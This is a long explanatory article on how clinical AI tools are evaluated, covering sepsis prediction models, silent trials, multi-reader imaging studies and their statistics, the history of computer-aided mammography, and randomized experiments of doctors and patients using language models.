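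Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can adjust it using its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions over 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Staff received alerts from version 2, while version 1 ran silently. The researchers set the cut-offs to give 60% sensitivity at every site.

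| Range across the four health systems | Version 1, hidden from staff | Version 2, in use |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Version 2 was clearly better, but most of its alerts were still false. It also needs a blood count to give a reliable score in the first hour. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis became ill within that hour without a blood count, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. If version 2 caught 60% of the rest, it caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

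The cut-off that gave 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, on a scale of 0 to 100. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's cut-off. The model also did better at the two systems that included community or safety-net hospitals than at the two large academic centres, where patients tended to stay longer and often developed sepsis later. A hospital therefore needs to check the model on its own patients rather than rely on an average from other sites.

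The AUC also depends on how researchers count predictions. The AUCs in the table treat each hospital visit as one case. When the researchers tested whether each score predicted sepsis in the next four hours, version 2's AUC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86. This second measure is closer to what a nurse needs to know when an alert appears.

Epic reported that, as of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2 and more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1. The comparison did not test whether either version reduces deaths.

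### Running a model silently

Because version 2 was already sending alerts, it could have influenced its own test. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert might have prompted a doctor to do both, which would have made the alert look correct. Sepsis rates stayed close to earlier levels, so the effect was probably small. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts.

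A silent trial before launch avoids this problem. It usually goes like this:

1. Engineers connect the model to live hospital data and fix its version and cut-off.
2. The model runs at the moment when staff would use it, and the system stores its output where they can't see it.
3. Staff treat patients as usual.
4. Once the diagnosis or outcome is clear, researchers compare it with the stored output.

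Great Ormond Street Hospital in London did this for six months in 2024 with a model that predicts how long a child with heart disease will stay in hospital. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the model made a prediction at each of 1,052 admissions and that the researchers checked the results month by month. The method would be the same for a diagnostic model.

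Silent trials can catch failures that a test on old records misses. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model that looks for blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than chance, on live patients, whose care did not depend on the model. The researchers found changes in the children's ages, the mix of left and right kidneys with a blockage, and the format of the images. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent data. Testing on new data was important because a model tends to look good on the cases its developers used to repair it.

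A silent trial can detect several kinds of problem:

- Missing inputs, such as a blood count that the laboratory hasn't finished when the model needs it.
- Delays, as when a warning arrives after the doctor has already ordered treatment.
- Drift, a gradual change in patients or data that makes the model less accurate from month to month.
- Poor calibration, when the risks that the model predicts are too high or too low for local patients.

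Silent running doesn't solve the problem of patients whom nobody tested. If the model flags someone with an illness that staff never look for, the alert will still count as false unless researchers go back and check. Hiding the output also raises an ethical problem, because the model may have detected a cancer that the radiologist missed. Researchers need to decide before the trial who will review the hidden results, and how soon.

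A silent trial also can't show what staff would do with the output. Yousef and colleagues note that it can't establish whether a tool saves time, changes decisions or improves patients' health. Researchers could use silent data to work out that a sepsis model would raise 21 to 35 alerts for each case in the next 12 hours, as version 2 did, but not how soon nurses would start to ignore them.

Some tools can't run silently. A sepsis model needs only data that the hospital already collects, but a chatbot such as AMIE takes a history by questioning patients, so they have to use it even in its first live test.

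## Reader studies: the same images read with and without AI

Reader studies test how clinicians respond to a tool's output, which silent trials can't show. Clinicians interpret the same past images with and without the tool, and researchers score both sets of answers.

Makers of imaging software often use reader studies to get permission to sell their products. In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared RevealAI-Lung, which scores nodules on lung scans. The FDA's summary (2026) mentions reader studies for both this product and the older one it was compared with.

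### The multi-reader, multi-case design

In the most common design, every reader interprets every case twice, once with the tool and once without. A very good radiologist then can't skew the comparison, because she is very good in both conditions. This design also needs fewer readers. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, give an example in which 8 readers and 134 cases are enough. With different readers in each condition, the same study would need 20 readers and about the same number of cases.

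Researchers leave a gap between the two readings, often four weeks or more, so that readers forget the images. They should also vary which condition comes first. In *Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography*, all four readers worked without AI first and with it six weeks later. Anything they had learned from the first session would have counted in the AI's favour. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision–Language Models in Ultrasound Imaging*, rated an ultrasound study at high risk of bias for using a fixed order like this.

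*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoided the problem by splitting the cases into two sets. In each session, the nine readers had AI for one set and not for the other. The sets included ten cases in which the AI had raised a false alarm, which let the researchers look for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong.

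Readers usually give each case a confidence score as well as a yes or no. Researchers use the scores to calculate each reader's AUC with and without AI, but a higher AUC doesn't guarantee better yes-or-no decisions. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, AI modestly raised the AUC of six readers without significantly changing their diagnostic accuracy.

### Testing a difference in AUC

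Suppose the average AUC rises from 0.80 without AI to 0.84 with it. The rise could be luck in two ways: the researchers may have picked cases that suit the software, or readers who benefit from it unusually. If they ignore the second possibility, their result applies only to the people who took part. The Obuchowski–Rockette test allows for both. Call a reader's AUC with AI minus the same reader's AUC without it the reader's gain. The test statistic is:

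F = MS(T) ÷ [MS(T×R) + *r* × (Cov2 − Cov3)]

- *r* is the number of readers.
- MS(T) reflects the size of the average gain. It equals *r* × (average gain)² ÷ 2.
- MS(T×R) reflects how unevenly the readers gained. It is half the variance of their individual gains.
- Cov2 is the covariance between two readers' errors in the same condition. An error here is the gap between a reader's AUC on these cases and the AUC that reader would average over many sets of cases.
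- Cov3 is the covariance between two readers' errors when one has AI and the other doesn't.

The difference Cov2 − Cov3 represents chance error that the readers share. If the set happens to contain many cases on which the software does well, every reader's measured gain will be too high, and averaging over more readers won't correct it. Researchers can estimate the covariances by recalculating the AUCs with one case left out at a time. If the estimated difference is negative, they set it to zero.

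F is the square of the average gain divided by its standard error, the typical size of the error due to luck. When planning a study, researchers can predict the standard error (SE) from this formula:

SE² = (2 ÷ *r*) × [V(TR) + V(E) − Cov1 + (*r* − 1) × (Cov2 − Cov3)]

V(E) is the variance of one reader's error in one condition, and Cov1 is the covariance between the same reader's errors with and without AI. These two terms and the other covariances fall to about a tenth with ten times as many cases. V(TR) is half the variance of the readers' true gains. Adding cases doesn't change it, because some readers really benefit more than others, so only adding readers reduces its effect.

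Here is an invented example. Let V(TR) be 0.0002, which means that true gains vary between readers with a standard deviation of 0.02. With 100 cases, let V(E) be 0.0010, Cov1 0.0004, and Cov2 − Cov3 0.0001. For three readers:

SE² = (2 ÷ 3) × [0.0002 + 0.0010 − 0.0004 + 2 × 0.0001] = 0.00067, so SE = 0.026

With 1,000 cases, everything in the brackets except V(TR) falls to a tenth:

SE² = (2 ÷ 3) × [0.0002 + 0.00010 − 0.00004 + 2 × 0.00001] = 0.00019, so SE = 0.014

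The average gain must then exceed a certain number of standard errors to be statistically significant. That number is about 2 with many readers but can be above 4 with three, because three gains give a poor estimate of how much readers in general differ. The exact number depends on the test's degrees of freedom, which equal (*r* − 1) × [denominator of F ÷ MS(T×R)]².

| Readers | Cases | Standard error | Average gain needed for significance |
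|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 0.026 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.018 | 0.037 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.014 | 0.028 |

With three readers, increasing the number of cases from 1,000 to 10,000 does not make a study better at detecting a difference between reading with and without AI. The standard error falls slightly, but the difference must be more standard errors from zero to be statistically significant. A study with ten readers and 200 cases is much better at detecting a difference, and it needs only a fifteenth as many readings as the study with three readers and 10,000 cases.

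Hillis and Schartz found the same pattern with real data from five radiologists who looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of magnetic resonance images. They calculated that a new study would need 134 cases with eight readers, or 213 with five, to have an 80% chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.05. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough. A five-reader study would need 126 cases if its conclusions applied only to those five readers. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for any study meant to apply to readers in general.

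### A study of fetal ultrasound software

Sonio Suspect is FDA-cleared software that looks for eight abnormal findings on ultrasound images of a fetus, such as a missing heart chamber. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 13 American physicians. The research team included employees of Sonio, which makes the software. Each physician read the same 750 still images twice, once with the software and once without, at least 28 days apart. A third of the images showed one of the eight findings, according to a majority of three experts.

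| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUC | 0.689 | 0.909 |
| Sensitivity | 54.2% | 88.5% |
| Specificity | 80.7% | 87.9% |
| Time per image | 40 seconds | 23 seconds |

With the software, sensitivity rose for all 13 physicians, by 18 to 66 percentage points. Specificity rose for ten of them and fell by no more than five points for the other three.

A gain of 0.22 in AUC is very large for this kind of study. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* lists reader studies that supported approvals in Japan. In one, 20 doctors looked for aneurysms in 200 cases, and their score on a measure similar to the AUC rose from 0.717 to 0.751 with AI. In another, 18 doctors read 320 cases for lung nodules, and the AUC rose from 0.709 to 0.769. The gain was smaller for eyonis LCS, a lung cancer tool, where the AUC rose from 0.828 to 0.843, according to *Median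 LCS (internal name) / eyonis LCS (trade name) (1.0)*, the consultancy Innolitics' extract from an FDA filing.

Part of Sonio's advantage probably comes from the study's set-up. The physicians did not know which eight findings the software covered, and the researchers counted a finding only if the physician reported it. When turned on, the software displayed a verdict on each finding relevant to the view being read. It may therefore have helped partly by reminding physicians what to look for, as a printed checklist could. A third reading with a checklist and no AI would have separated the effect of the reminder from that of the verdicts.

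The readers also had only single images. In a clinic, a doctor who is unsure about a heart chamber can look at a moving clip or another view. Morisset and colleagues acknowledge that still images made the task harder than usual for both the physicians and the software. If physicians normally find more than 54% of these abnormalities, fewer remain for the software to help them find.

The software's results differed from the experts' in 12% of cases. When it missed a finding, the physicians agreed with it 70% of the time, and when it raised a false alarm, they agreed 76% of the time. The 70% figure is hard to interpret because the physicians missed 46% of findings without AI. The 76% figure looks more like automation bias, since their false alarm rate without AI was only 19%. But images the software gets wrong may also be unusually confusing for people, so a fair comparison would use the same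 physicians' unaided readings of those images.

### How test conditions change the result

A third of Sonio's test images were abnormal, a far higher proportion than in a clinic. If only 1% were abnormal and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the physicians' positive predictive value with the software would fall from about 79% to about 7%.

Sensitivity and specificity may not stay the same, though, because people may read differently when disease is rare. *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) cites an experiment in which Evans and colleagues added 100 breast cancers to ordinary clinical work so slowly that only about 1% of the cases had cancer. Six radiologists missed 30% of them. When half the cases in a test set were cancers, they missed 12% of the same cancers. The setting changed along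 with the prevalence, so the experiment can't show which was responsible. In another study the paper cites, 14 radiologists read chest images at five levels of prevalence, all in a laboratory, and their AUCs did not change. Rarity may therefore make radiologists less willing to call something abnormal without making them worse at telling ill patients from healthy ones. That shift would still change how many cancers they find.

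Readers in a study also know that their mistakes, whether missed cancers or unnecessary recalls, won't affect any patient. *The "laboratory" effect* (2008) compared how nine experienced radiologists read the same mammograms in the clinic and in an experiment. They did significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another. If radiologists are less careful in a study, AI could look more useful than it is, because it can catch errors that they would not have made at work.

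The evidence on this is mixed, though. In *Screening Mammography* (Soh, Lee and colleagues, 2013), ten expert readers in Australia reread cases they had previously read at work. When they had the women's earlier mammograms, their test answers agreed with their clinical ones at 0.72 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement. Five other experts who read one set twice under identical conditions agreed with themselves at only 0.77, so most of the disagreement was ordinary inconsistency. If anything, the ten readers seemed to find more cancers in the test than at work, although the difference in sensitivity was not significant.

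Radiologists' scores on test sets seem to be a poor guide to their clinical performance. Miglioretti and colleagues gave sets of about 110 mammograms to 83 radiologists and compared the results with their clinical records. The correlation was 0.15 for sensitivity and 0.14 for specificity, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. The correlation for sensitivity rose to 0.46 for sets with 15 cancers that were hard to see, but was close to zero for sets with 30 cancers. A realistic set therefore needs a small number of difficult cancers, but having so few makes the estimate of sensitivity less precise.

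Missing information can also distort the comparison. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, seven radiologists had no earlier images or clinical information about the children, though radiologists normally use both. *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection* reports that in most studies, earlier mammograms reduce false alarms without affecting how many cancers radiologists find. A spot that has looked the same for years is probably harmless. If a study withholds earlier images, it may credit the software with preventing false alarms that those images would have prevented anyway.

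Time pressure also differs between these studies and a clinic. Soh's readers had no time limit. Sonio's physicians had about two days to read 750 images, but had no other work to do. In a clinic, a doctor may be interrupted, or may be reading the last scan of a long day. Software could help a tired doctor more than a rested one, or a tired doctor could be more likely to accept its mistakes. Researchers can't find out which from a reader study without these pressures.

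### Computer-aided detection for mammograms

Radiologists have adopted software to help them read images before. In the 1990s, companies developed computer-aided detection (CAD), which marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. Studies on selected mammograms were promising, and the FDA approved CAD in 1998. Few clinics used it until 2002, when Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began to pay more for it. By 2008, radiologists used CAD for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

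In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study of 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which started using CAD between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after the change, and biopsies rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could have been due to chance. The number of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Across all 43 facilities, the AUC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it.

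Not everyone accepted this. In 2008, AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* covered a rival study by Gromet and colleagues, who found that CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls. Critics could also point out that Fenton's data came from the early years of CAD, when radiologists were still learning to use it and most mammograms were on film.

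Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) dealt with both objections in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. They studied 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

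Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without it, sensitivity was lower with CAD (83.3% against 89.6%), though Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup result. Neither study randomized the use of CAD, so other differences between clinics or patients could have hidden a small benefit, but a large one would have been hard to miss in so many mammograms.

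The number of false marks is a likely reason for the failure. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, even on the most optimistic estimate, CAD would find one extra cancer per 1,000 women and put 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on their mammograms. A radiologist would have to dismiss all the false marks and still act on the one that showed the cancer. Radiologists may also have relaxed when CAD marked nothing. In an earlier reader study by Taplin and colleagues, radiologists were less likely to call certain visible lesions abnormal if CAD had left them unmarked.

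Reader studies don't deserve all the blame for this, because many of the early favourable studies tested the software alone, measuring whether CAD marked cancers on selected mammograms. In a later, large reader study with digital mammograms, CAD had no effect on radiologists' interpretations, much as Lehman found in practice. A good reader study before approval might have shown this earlier.

In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, Fenton responded to Lehman's results by urging Congress to stop paying for the software. He also argued that society should not invest heavily in any new medical technology until large studies prove that it works in practice.

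There is good evidence that current AI is far more accurate than the old programs, as its defenders argue. On 258 cases, Lunit's breast-screening software had an AUC of 0.943, against an average of 0.898 for 15 radiologists, according to Innolitics. It can also compare a scan with earlier ones. But the 258-case test again measured the software alone. On a larger set of 3,277 scans, the software's specificity was 77.6% at the default cut-off, so it would flag about 220 of every 1,000 healthy women if that figure held in screening. That is far more manageable than thousands of marks, but still over twice as many women as Lehman's radiologists recalled unnecessarily. The benefit would depend on whether radiologists can tell which flags to dismiss. Researchers have to test this in routine screening, as a Swedish team has since done in a randomised trial.

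## Experiments in which people use a language model on test cases

A doctor who consults an LLM has to decide what to type and whether to believe the reply. Researchers can test both decisions together by giving people written cases and randomly assigning who may use an LLM. Unlike in most reader studies, each person usually works either with the LLM or without it, probably because a patient's story is easier to remember than an image.

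In these experiments, researchers randomly assign tools to doctors and mark their written answers. Headlines often correctly call them randomised trials, but no patients take part. In the Kenyan trial, by contrast, Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients and counted how often treatment failed. A synthesis by Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), cited by Babu and colleagues, found 1,857 LLM studies with simulated scenarios and 1,704 with exam-style tasks, but only 1,048 with data from real patients.

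### Why GPT-4 did better without the doctors

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. The cases were unpublished, and researchers later used them to test o1-preview. They described real patients, but Goh's team replaced terms that would have given the answer away, changing "livedo reticularis", for example, to a purple, red, lacy rash.

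For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, gave findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the result is consistent with either a useful gain or a small loss.

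GPT-4 alone scored 92%, based on only 18 answers (three for each case), but its lead over the doctors without it was statistically significant. The comparison was a little unfair to the doctors who used GPT-4. The researchers had refined their instructions to the model over several attempts and gave it the full case each time, while the doctors had no training in using it, and 14 of the 50 had used ChatGPT once or never. The doctors with GPT-4 may therefore have lost some accuracy by asking poor questions and some by rejecting good answers, but the scores don't show how much each contributed.

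Goh and colleagues suggested teaching doctors to write better prompts. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan with doctors who had received such training. Among the 58 who finished, those with an LLM scored 71.4% and those without one scored 42.6%. The gain was far larger than in the American trial, but it doesn't show that the training worked, because both groups had it. The doctors without an LLM also scored much lower than their American counterparts, which left more room for improvement. The doctors with an LLM still scored 11.5 points below the LLM alone.

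Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, changed the tool instead. They used the same six cases and wrote instructions that made GPT-4 compare its own analysis with the clinician's. Chance assigned 70 clinicians to one of two procedures:

- **AI first:** the clinician pasted in the case, read GPT-4's analysis and then answered.
- **AI second:** the clinician answered, pasted in the case and those answers, read GPT-4's analysis and a list of agreements and disagreements, and then kept or changed the answers.

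Participants averaged 85% when they used AI first and 82% when they used it second, compared with 75% without AI. The difference between the two AI procedures was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%.

No group worked without AI throughout, and the 75% comes from the AI-second group's first answers. Comparing the AI-first group with those answers is still a randomised comparison, but the AI-second group knew they would get a second try and may have taken less care with the first. The AI-second group's gain is harder to interpret because those clinicians looked at each case again after seeing the analysis, and some might have improved their answers just by thinking for longer.

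Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement on Goh's result to the new procedure, because GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials. That is plausible, but the trials also differed in other ways. In Everett's trial, a facilitator showed everyone how to paste in the whole case, and 67% of the clinicians used generative AI more than once a month, compared with 42% in Goh's trial.

In the AI-second procedure, GPT-4 was supposed to analyse the case independently, but the clinician's answers influenced it even when it was instructed to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time in the AI-second group and 3% of the time in the AI-first group. A clinician who wants an independent second opinion should therefore ask for it before typing in a suspected diagnosis.

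### Decisions about treatment

Many treatment decisions have no single right answer. A doctor might order an immediate biopsy of a 2 cm spot on the lung if the patient is unlikely to return for follow-up, but repeated scans if the patient has a short life expectancy. Goh's second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), tested such decisions. It gave 92 doctors five cases, with new information provided in stages, and experts wrote the marking guides.

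Doctors who used GPT-4 scored 43.0% on the test cases, compared with 35.7% for doctors who did not. After adjustment, the difference was 6.5 percentage points. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the doctors who used it. Doctors using GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case.

Doctors who used GPT-4 also wrote longer answers, and longer answers tended to score higher because the graders didn't penalize wrong suggestions. After the researchers adjusted for length, the gain fell to 3.7 points. This adjustment may understate the benefit, since some answers may have been longer because GPT-4 reminded the doctor of something important. Graders also rated possible harm and found little difference. They judged 7.7% of answers written with GPT-4 capable of causing severe harm, compared with 7.5% of those written without it.

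The researchers wondered whether GPT-4 helped partly by making doctors slow down. They proposed adding a group of doctors who pause to consider other factors without an LLM, to separate the effect of pausing from the effect of the advice.

### Faster, more confident and no more accurate

Goh and Everett tested general-purpose models, whereas Prof. Valmed is an LLM made for doctors and certified for sale in the European Union. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports on a trial in which Johannes Knitza and colleagues gave three rheumatology cases to 82 doctors in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists. Some of the doctors had access to Prof. Valmed. The others could use any resource except an LLM, according to the trial's registration on Syfrah.

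| | With Prof. Valmed | Without it | Prof. Valmed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 33.3% | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| Correct diagnosis among three | 49.2% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds | not reported |

Only the difference in time was statistically significant. The trial also shows why a control group matters. Doctors in the Prof. Valmed group were right 22% of the time before they consulted the tool. A study of that group alone would have suggested that the tool raised accuracy by 11 percentage points, but the other doctors did just as well with their usual resources.

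The doctors' confidence rose faster than their accuracy. They gave their diagnoses an average probability of 39% before using Prof. Valmed and 57% afterwards, and the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 17 points to 24. The researchers found signs that many doctors relied on the tool too much, which could also explain part of the time saved, since doctors finish sooner when they stop checking.

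Three cases are too few to judge a tool for rheumatology. All three came from published reports, and the diagnoses included Cogan syndrome, a rare disease that affects the eyes and ears. A tool that always got only one of the three right would score 33.3%. The result gives reason to doubt that Prof. Valmed makes doctors more accurate on difficult cases, but it is little evidence of whether the tool helps with common complaints such as gout.

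### How large the average gain is

Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, combined 15 studies covering 498 doctors and 7,274 case evaluations. They found a Hedges' g of 0.20 in favour of LLM assistance, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.29. Hedges' g puts results from different marking scales on a common scale:

Hedges' g = (average score with the LLM − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for small samples

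The standard deviation describes how widely scores vary. Goh and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of 16.2 points when they planned their first trial. With that standard deviation, a g of 0.20 is a gain of about 3 points out of 100. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen answer written with an LLM would then score higher than a randomly chosen answer written without one about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no benefit. The gains in Goh's two trials correspond to a g of roughly 0.12 for diagnosis and 0.40 for treatment decisions.

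The same g can represent a larger benefit when graders mark each diagnosis as right or wrong. If doctors are right half the time without help, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, and a g of 0.20 is about 10 extra correct diagnoses per 100 cases. That would be well worth having if it carried over to patients. Whether an effect of 0.20 is small therefore depends on what the study measured.

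Tretow's preprint (December 2025) reports that the benefit varied substantially between studies, for reasons that remain unclear. A newer, more cautious review, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), pooled two studies that scored diagnosis or treatment decisions. It found an average gain of 4.9 points, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 9.1. The 95% prediction interval, which estimates the range of effects to expect in a new setting, ran from −32 to 41 points. That interval is so wide mostly because the review pooled only two studies, so it is not evidence that an LLM would ever lower doctors' scores by 32 points.

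Wang and colleagues found no overall time saving. In the three studies they pooled, participants were on average 0.4 minutes per case faster without the LLM, with an uncertainty of more than four minutes in each direction. The time Prof. Valmed saved on three short cases may therefore not carry over to other tools or to longer visits.

Both reviews cover research only up to June 2025, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. Newer models may give better advice, so the pooled gains reflect early tools. A more accurate model won't necessarily make doctors better at telling good advice from bad.

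### Ignoring good advice and accepting bad advice

Doctors can lose accuracy by dismissing correct advice or by accepting wrong advice. Fixing one can make the other worse, as an invented example shows. Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 70 of 100 cases and an LLM is right in 80. In 20 cases only the LLM is right, and in 10 only the doctor is. If *s* is the share of the 20 in which the doctor switches to the LLM's answer, and *w* is the share of the 10, then:

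Correct diagnoses with the LLM = 70 + 20*s* − 10*w*

A doctor who always switches to the LLM's answer gets 80, the same as the LLM alone. One who switches in 80% of the cases where the LLM is right and 80% of those where it is wrong gets 78. Warning that doctor to be more sceptical might cut both shares to 40%, which would lower the total to 74. To beat the LLM, the doctor has to switch more often when the LLM is right than when it is wrong. For example, switching in 90% of the first group and 20% of the second would give 86.

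A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, cited in the trade magazine Medical Economics, found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone. The magazine also describes algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a program's advice even after learning that the program is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject have found this tendency, which is strongest among highly trained experts.

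Researchers can test whether doctors follow wrong advice by planting errors in a language model's recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered checking an LLM's output. Each doctor had six cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

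Doctors who received the flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others. After adjustment, the differences were 14 and 18 percentage points. These are averages over all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors affected only those three cases, the differences on them were about twice as large.

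The paper describes this as automation bias, but the trial's design can't establish how much of the loss came from it, because the comparison group received correct advice. A doctor who spotted and ignored every planted error would still have missed that help, and would probably have scored lower for that reason alone. A third group without ChatGPT would have shown whether wrong advice left doctors worse off than no advice. In the earlier Pakistani trial, trained doctors without an LLM scored only 42.6%, though the cases may have been different.

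*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment with mammograms which suggests that wrong advice can make radiologists much less accurate. Dratsch and colleagues told 27 radiologists that suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Without the suggestions, radiologists would probably have rated more than a fifth of those 12 mammograms correctly, unless the mammograms were exceptionally hard.

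Everett's trial gives a rough idea of how often AI advice helps and hurts when researchers haven't planted errors in it. The marking scheme awarded up to 4 of its 19 points for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most directly affect a patient. After clinicians in the AI-second group read GPT-4's analysis, their score on these parts rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Most of the falls were by one point. These scores can't establish whether the gains outweigh the losses, because that depends on which patients are in the 8%.

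Specialists may be better at catching mistakes. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a trial of Google's AMIE, general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations (invented facts) in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. The cardiologists usually noticed the hallucinations, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall with AMIE than without it. Many of the hallucinations were mild, such as assuming the patient's sex.

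Doctors in most of these experiments could study the advice at their own pace. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a more realistic setup, in which a voice-based assistant made suggestions while doctors were still gathering facts from a simulated patient. The researchers again saw signs of over-reliance.

### Whether explanations help

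An LLM's explanation of its answer should help a doctor judge whether to accept it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists and 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and at least one scan. One group had no LLM. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons, or as one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

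| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no LLM | Followed when correct | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first on list) | 2.5 points | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91% to 94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was also correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's errors.

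The table only partly supports this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning rejected wrong advice far more often than those who saw a list, but no more often than those who saw little or no explanation. The 30% figure comes from only four cases, because GPT-4 got the other 16 right in that format. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, so those radiologists had better advice.

The researchers tried to separate the explanation's effect from that of GPT-4's accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after they adjusted for accuracy, but the benefit was no longer significant when they kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. They correctly note that this removes the cases where the format could make the most difference, but the explanation's own effect remains uncertain.

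The result for lists of possible diagnoses is a more useful warning, because many diagnostic assistants, including AMIE, produce them. Doctors often write such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop looking for a sixth possibility. The maker of an assistant could test this explanation by showing the same cases with shorter lists, or by asking doctors to write their own list first.

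### Members of the public

Patients have less medical knowledge to judge an answer with, and they may not know which symptoms to mention. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, people did much worse than the models they consulted. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to use one of three LLMs or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted health website. Participants imagined themselves in an everyday medical situation, chose a response from five options ranging from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

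The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the LLM users. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do. LLM users chose correctly at most 44.2% of the time, while the models alone averaged 56.3%. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

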